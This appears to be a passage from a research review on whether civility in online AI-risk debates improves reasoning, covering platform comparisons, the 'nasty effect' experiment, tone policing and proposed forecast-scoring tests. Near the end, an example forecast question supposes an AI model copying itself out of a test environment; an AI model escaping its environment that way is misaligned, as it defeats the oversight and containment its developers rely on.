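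In an example with invented numbers, 20% of posts about AI are toxic on X and 8% on Mastodon, a gap of 12 points. Among people who post about AI on both sites, 14% of their posts on X are toxic and 10% of their posts on Mastodon, a gap of 4 points. The platform would then explain roughly a third of the overall gap, and differences in who posts there would explain the rest.

Comparing the same people's posts on two platforms wouldn't isolate the effect of the software, because the audience changes too. *Reputation Transfer in the Twitter Diaspora* found that people with many followers on X also tended to have many on Threads, but it found no such link for Mastodon or Truth Social. Someone who argues about AI in front of 50,000 people on X may be gentler on Mastodon because only 300 people are listening. People may also save their angriest thoughts for whichever site rewards them. And those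 who keep two accounts may be unusually keen on social media, so the result might not hold for anyone else.

When a government bans a platform, its users have less choice about leaving. Brazil blocked X from August to October 2024, and Salloum and colleagues list the ban among the likely reasons for Bluesky's growth. Researchers could compare what the same Brazilians wrote about AI on X before the ban, on Bluesky during it and on X afterwards. If they became politer on Bluesky and ruder again on their return, the change would be hard to attribute to their personalities. The test would be good but imperfect, because they still chose Bluesky over other sites, and many of their friends and opponents moved with them or fell silent.

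### Changing the rules in one place

Researchers can also study a single platform before and after its rules change. Suppose a subreddit about AI starts to require a reason with every claim about extinction, and its share of toxic comments falls from 30% to 22%. If the share in similar subreddits without the rule falls from 30% to 27% over the same months, the rule's estimated effect is the 8-point drop minus 3 points, or 5 percentage points.

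The next step is to look at who was posting. If people who posted both before and after the rule became politer, the rule probably changed how they wrote. If they carried on as before and the rudest members left, it worked by changing the membership. A moderator might be happy with either result, but the second would improve the wider debate about AI risk much less, since the people who left would probably be rude elsewhere.

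LessWrong introduced separate votes on quality and agreement about two months before the EA Forum did. The two sites share many members and topics, so researchers could test the effect of the change by using the EA Forum as a comparison for those two months. They could check whether sceptical comments about extinction on LessWrong received higher scores or fuller replies after the change, and whether the same happened on the EA Forum once it made the same change. Two months of comments is a small sample, but the comments are public and many are about catastrophe, which the studies of Reddit and TikTok mostly don't cover.

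## Does civility make people reason better about risk?

A new voting rule or a stricter moderator can make a forum politer. Researchers can measure this fairly well, but they rarely check whether members also get better at judging how dangerous AI is. The relevant experiments were about nanotechnology, vaccines and party politics, not AI. They suggest that rude comments can change how some readers see a risk, though the results are mixed. There is hardly any evidence that politeness improves judgement, and the closest thing to a direct test found no effect.

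### The "nasty effect" experiment

*The "Nasty Effect"* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiment on rudeness and risk. The researchers wanted to study how opinions form, so they chose a subject few people knew much about: nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the smallest scales. A representative sample of Americans read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill bacteria but can contaminate water. *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories* (2013), by team members Brossard and Scheufele, gives the number of participants as 1,183, but the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Trolls win* (2013) gives 2,338.

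Half the participants saw polite comments under the post, and the other half saw comments that made the same points with insults added. One insulting comment called anyone who missed the benefits an idiot, and another called readers stupid if they ignored the danger to fish.

The effect of rude comments depended on what people already thought, according to *On Online Trolls and Blogs* (2013), a blog post that lists the findings. Among people who read the rude comments, supporters of nanotechnology tended to see less risk and people with little support for it tended to see more. Very religious readers also saw more risk than less religious ones. Familiarity with nanotechnology made no significant difference.

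Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* quotes figures for participants who were already wary of the technology.

| Comments | Saw low risk | Saw high risk | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| Rude | 32% | 52% | 16% |

Among people who read rude comments, the share who saw high risk was only 6 points larger, and the share who saw low risk was 11 points smaller. Brossard said in an NPR interview carried by WFDD that people who read the rude comments "became more against the technology", but this was true only of wary readers, since supporters moved the other way.

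An insult contains no information about whether silver harms fish, so a reader who changes their estimate of the risk because of one has made a mistake. But the experiment doesn't show that people who read the polite comments reasoned well, because they rated the risk after reading a balanced article and there was no correct rating to compare theirs with.

### Later tests

Scheufele told Mother Jones (2013) that on a subject like climate change, controversy in the comments resonates more with readers' existing values. The magazine's writer reasoned that insults might polarize people even more on such subjects, but noted that this still needed study. A small experiment at the University of Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Is there a 'nasty effect'?", 2020), gives this idea some support. Its 162 participants were randomly assigned to read about either nanotechnology or nuclear power.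 Rude comments affected only those who read about nuclear power, and the effect depended on their existing attitudes.

The Zurich experiment did not replicate the original result for nanotechnology. This is weak evidence against the effect because, if participants were split evenly, each combination of technology and tone had only about 40 people.

A larger set of experiments gives more reason for doubt. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments, three about vaccines and one about genetically modified food, in which 3,226 Americans saw arguments between science deniers and defenders of science. Hostility made only a trivial to small difference to how persuasive either side was. The two results can both be true, since insults could polarize supporters and opponents without making either speaker more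 persuasive. Still, these experiments are evidence against rudeness having large effects on opinion.

Nobody seems to have repeated the nanotechnology experiment with an article about AI. AI risk is probably like nanotechnology for people who have barely thought about it, and more like nuclear power for people who already call each other doomers and shills.

### The argument for civility

People who think civility improves reasoning about risk usually rely on something like this argument:

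1. Rudeness hardens the views people already hold.
2. It drives people out of the discussion, especially those in the minority.
3. It takes attention away from reasons.
4. So people in a politer discussion would judge risks better.

The nanotechnology experiment supports the claim about hardening, and so does an experiment by Asker and Dinas on the comments sections of online media. They found that comments sections can polarize opinion even among people who see a range of views, because emotional comments encourage motivated reasoning, the habit of looking for reasons to keep a belief. They attribute this to emotional intensity, though, and a polite comment such as "I'm frightened that my children won't grow up" can also be very emotional.

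The evidence that rudeness drives people away is less consistent. *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022) combined 35 studies and found that incivility lowered political trust by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but its effects on participation varied between studies. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people spent less time on Facebook, so toxicity doesn't seem to repel readers in general. It may still repel the people who would add most to a debate, such as a labour economist who has a good objection but dislikes fights.

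Rudeness can take attention away from reasons when a ranking formula rewards angry replies. But a rude comment may also contain a reason, as the ones in the nanotechnology experiment did. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (Kobellarz, Brocic and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that heated argument can make a discussion more engaging while people still try to persuade each other with reasons.

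In an experiment with 1,246 people, Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder found that uncivil comments about a scientist lowered trust in that scientist but not in scientists generally or in scientific information (*The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*). This is only partly reassuring for AI risk, because readers have to choose which experts to trust, and an insult could affect that choice.

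The claim that civility improves judgement is the least tested step in the argument. In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) improved people's feelings about the other party relative to their own. This had no measurable effect on their intentions to share true or false news, or on their preference for sharing true news over false. A reminder about accuracy modestly increased that preference among some participants.

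Calianos and colleagues changed people's feelings rather than the tone of a discussion, but warmer feelings are one of the main ways civility is supposed to help. If warmth doesn't help people tell true news from false, it probably won't help them judge a forecast about AI either. Asking people to think about accuracy seems more likely to help than asking them to be civil.

### What civility rules can suppress

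Critics of civility rules object that some people have good reason to be angry. The Scientific American post describes a blog whose writers promised "not to fetishize civility over justice". They let members respond rudely to casual racism and sexism, so that the people affected didn't have to defend their humanity politely. An illustrator whose work an AI company used without permission could make a similar complaint if a moderator told them to calm down.

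The objection is even stronger for warnings about extinction. "Your company is risking everyone's lives" is a serious accusation however politely someone phrases it, so a moderator might remove it as a personal attack but would probably leave up "The risks seem manageable." A strict rule about tone therefore favours people who think the danger is small, whether or not they are right. A calm tone may also mislead readers about how worried the writer is.

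In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) tested a browser extension that warns users, as they write, when it predicts that a conversation is about to turn uncivil. They ran a two-month randomized experiment on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate. Users who got a warning spent 9% longer on their replies, asked more questions and wrote more formally. The effects were small, and the volunteers may have cared unusually strongly about civility.

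Chang and colleagues warn that such tools could discourage people from disagreeing at all. They also mention "tone policing", or objecting to how someone disagrees, which may systematically silence some social groups. Incivility is hardest to tell apart from plain disagreement on controversial subjects, where silencing people does the most harm.

The extension changed how people wrote, but the researchers didn't test whether it improved their arguments. One user avoided the word "you" and negative words "without changing the meat of my messages". That makes censorship less of a worry, but it also suggests the reasoning stayed the same.

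Platforms can discourage rudeness without deleting comments. *Resolving the Ethical Tension Between Creating a Civil Environment and Facilitating Free Expression Online* reports that people were less likely to post rudely when existing rude comments appeared in the middle of a list. An angry illustrator's comment would stay up, though fewer people might notice it.

Politeness can also hide a shared mistake. Members of a polite forum may all accept the same bad premise, and on sites such as LessWrong a newcomer who questions it risks losing karma. A rude outsider might be the only person willing to say the premise is wrong.

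### Productive disagreement about guns

Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, interviewed 20 Reddit users who argue about gun control, half for more regulation and half against. Most said they were willing to talk to opponents, but they rarely did. They expected hostility and feared downvotes, which lower their karma and can hide their comments. One user wanted separate buttons for agreement, much like those LessWrong has for comments.

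Productive conversations can happen in rude threads. One conservative described a "very constructive, very positive" exchange with two people who disagreed on many points, but had to ignore everyone else in the thread because the rest was "pretty toxic". Another said that posting in hostile anti-gun communities meant always being on the defensive, which "forces you to know what you're talking about". Hostility may therefore make some people prepare better, but it probably makes many more give up.

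The interviewees who had changed their minds often credited statistics. One moved towards gun control partly because of a post about the amount of gun violence. Another became less firmly opposed to regulation because the violence continued. These accounts are self-reported, and Magu and colleagues interviewed only active posters who agreed to take part. Still, the accounts suggest that good evidence matters at least as much as civility.

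Many interviewees also wanted stronger moderation, provided it was impartial. One user said moderators should judge how someone discusses a topic, "not the points that they make themselves". The rule would also be sensible for a forum about AI, if moderators could tell an alarming claim from an abusive one.

### Where arguments about AI risk diverge

*Why They Disagree* gives the most detailed account of where opposing arguments about AI diverge. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

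The researchers then looked for "root" disagreements between optimists and pessimists, which are those that don't depend on any other disagreement. The table shows how often these concerned each kind of premise. The rest were about definitions.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises about existential risk | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share of root disagreements about jobs |
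|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The two sides disagree mostly about what will happen and why. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a dangerous one. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

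Once the researchers controlled for topic, optimists and pessimists used much the same mix of premises. Pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion (5.85 against 5.47), but an extra premise strengthens an argument only if it supports the conclusion separately. If a conclusion needs five independent premises that are each 90% likely, the chance that all are true is 59%, and needing a sixth lowers it to 53%.

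Podcast guests are mostly experts, and they were talking to a host rather than to each other. Ordinary users on X may disagree for other reasons, including simple factual errors. The software could also have missed conflicts over values, since speakers left more than two fifths of their value premises unstated. But the researchers cite a separate project in which opposing experts worked together for months. That project also found that the experts disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and their views hardly converged.

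That project is good evidence that patience and goodwill don't settle the argument over AI risk. But the experts did find out where they differed, which is part of what productive disagreement requires, and civility may be most useful for keeping that possible. Koçak and colleagues worry that disputes about forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity. People who see a forecast as a sign of which side they're on are less likely to revise it when the evidence changes.

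### How to test reasoning directly

Researchers could repeat the nanotechnology experiment with an article about AI risk and four sets of comments: polite or rude, with or without reasons. This would separate the effect of tone from the effect of reasons. They would also need better measures than a rating of the risk.

The simplest measure is knowledge. Participants would answer factual questions before reading, straight afterwards and a month later, and could also sort true claims about AI from false ones. Comparing these results with changes in their opinions would show whether rude comments make people more extreme without stopping them from learning the facts.

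Participants could also write the best case for the view they reject. If someone who fears extinction wrote as an accelerationist, actual accelerationists would try to tell the text from a genuine one. The writer would pass if they mistook it for the genuine one about half the time. Pairs of opponents could also each write down, without conferring, the main premise on which they differ. If both named the same premise, they would at least agree on the source of their dispute.

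Forecasts can be checked against events. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (forecast − result)²

Suppose two people discuss whether an AI company will report within a year that a model has copied itself out of a test environment. One says 80% and the other 20%. If it happens, the first gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the second 0.64, where lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

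Someone could easily get one question right by luck, so researchers would need dozens, preferably ones on which the two camps give very different answers. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, and people who predict next year's models well may still be wrong about the long run. But LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how gradually AI will improve, so their predictions for the next few years should differ.

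Participants would make forecasts before a discussion and revise them afterwards. If the average score (lower is better) fell from 0.22 to 0.18 in both polite and rude discussions, talking would have helped and politeness would have made no difference. If it fell only in the polite ones, advocates of civility would have evidence that it improves forecasts, which they now lack.
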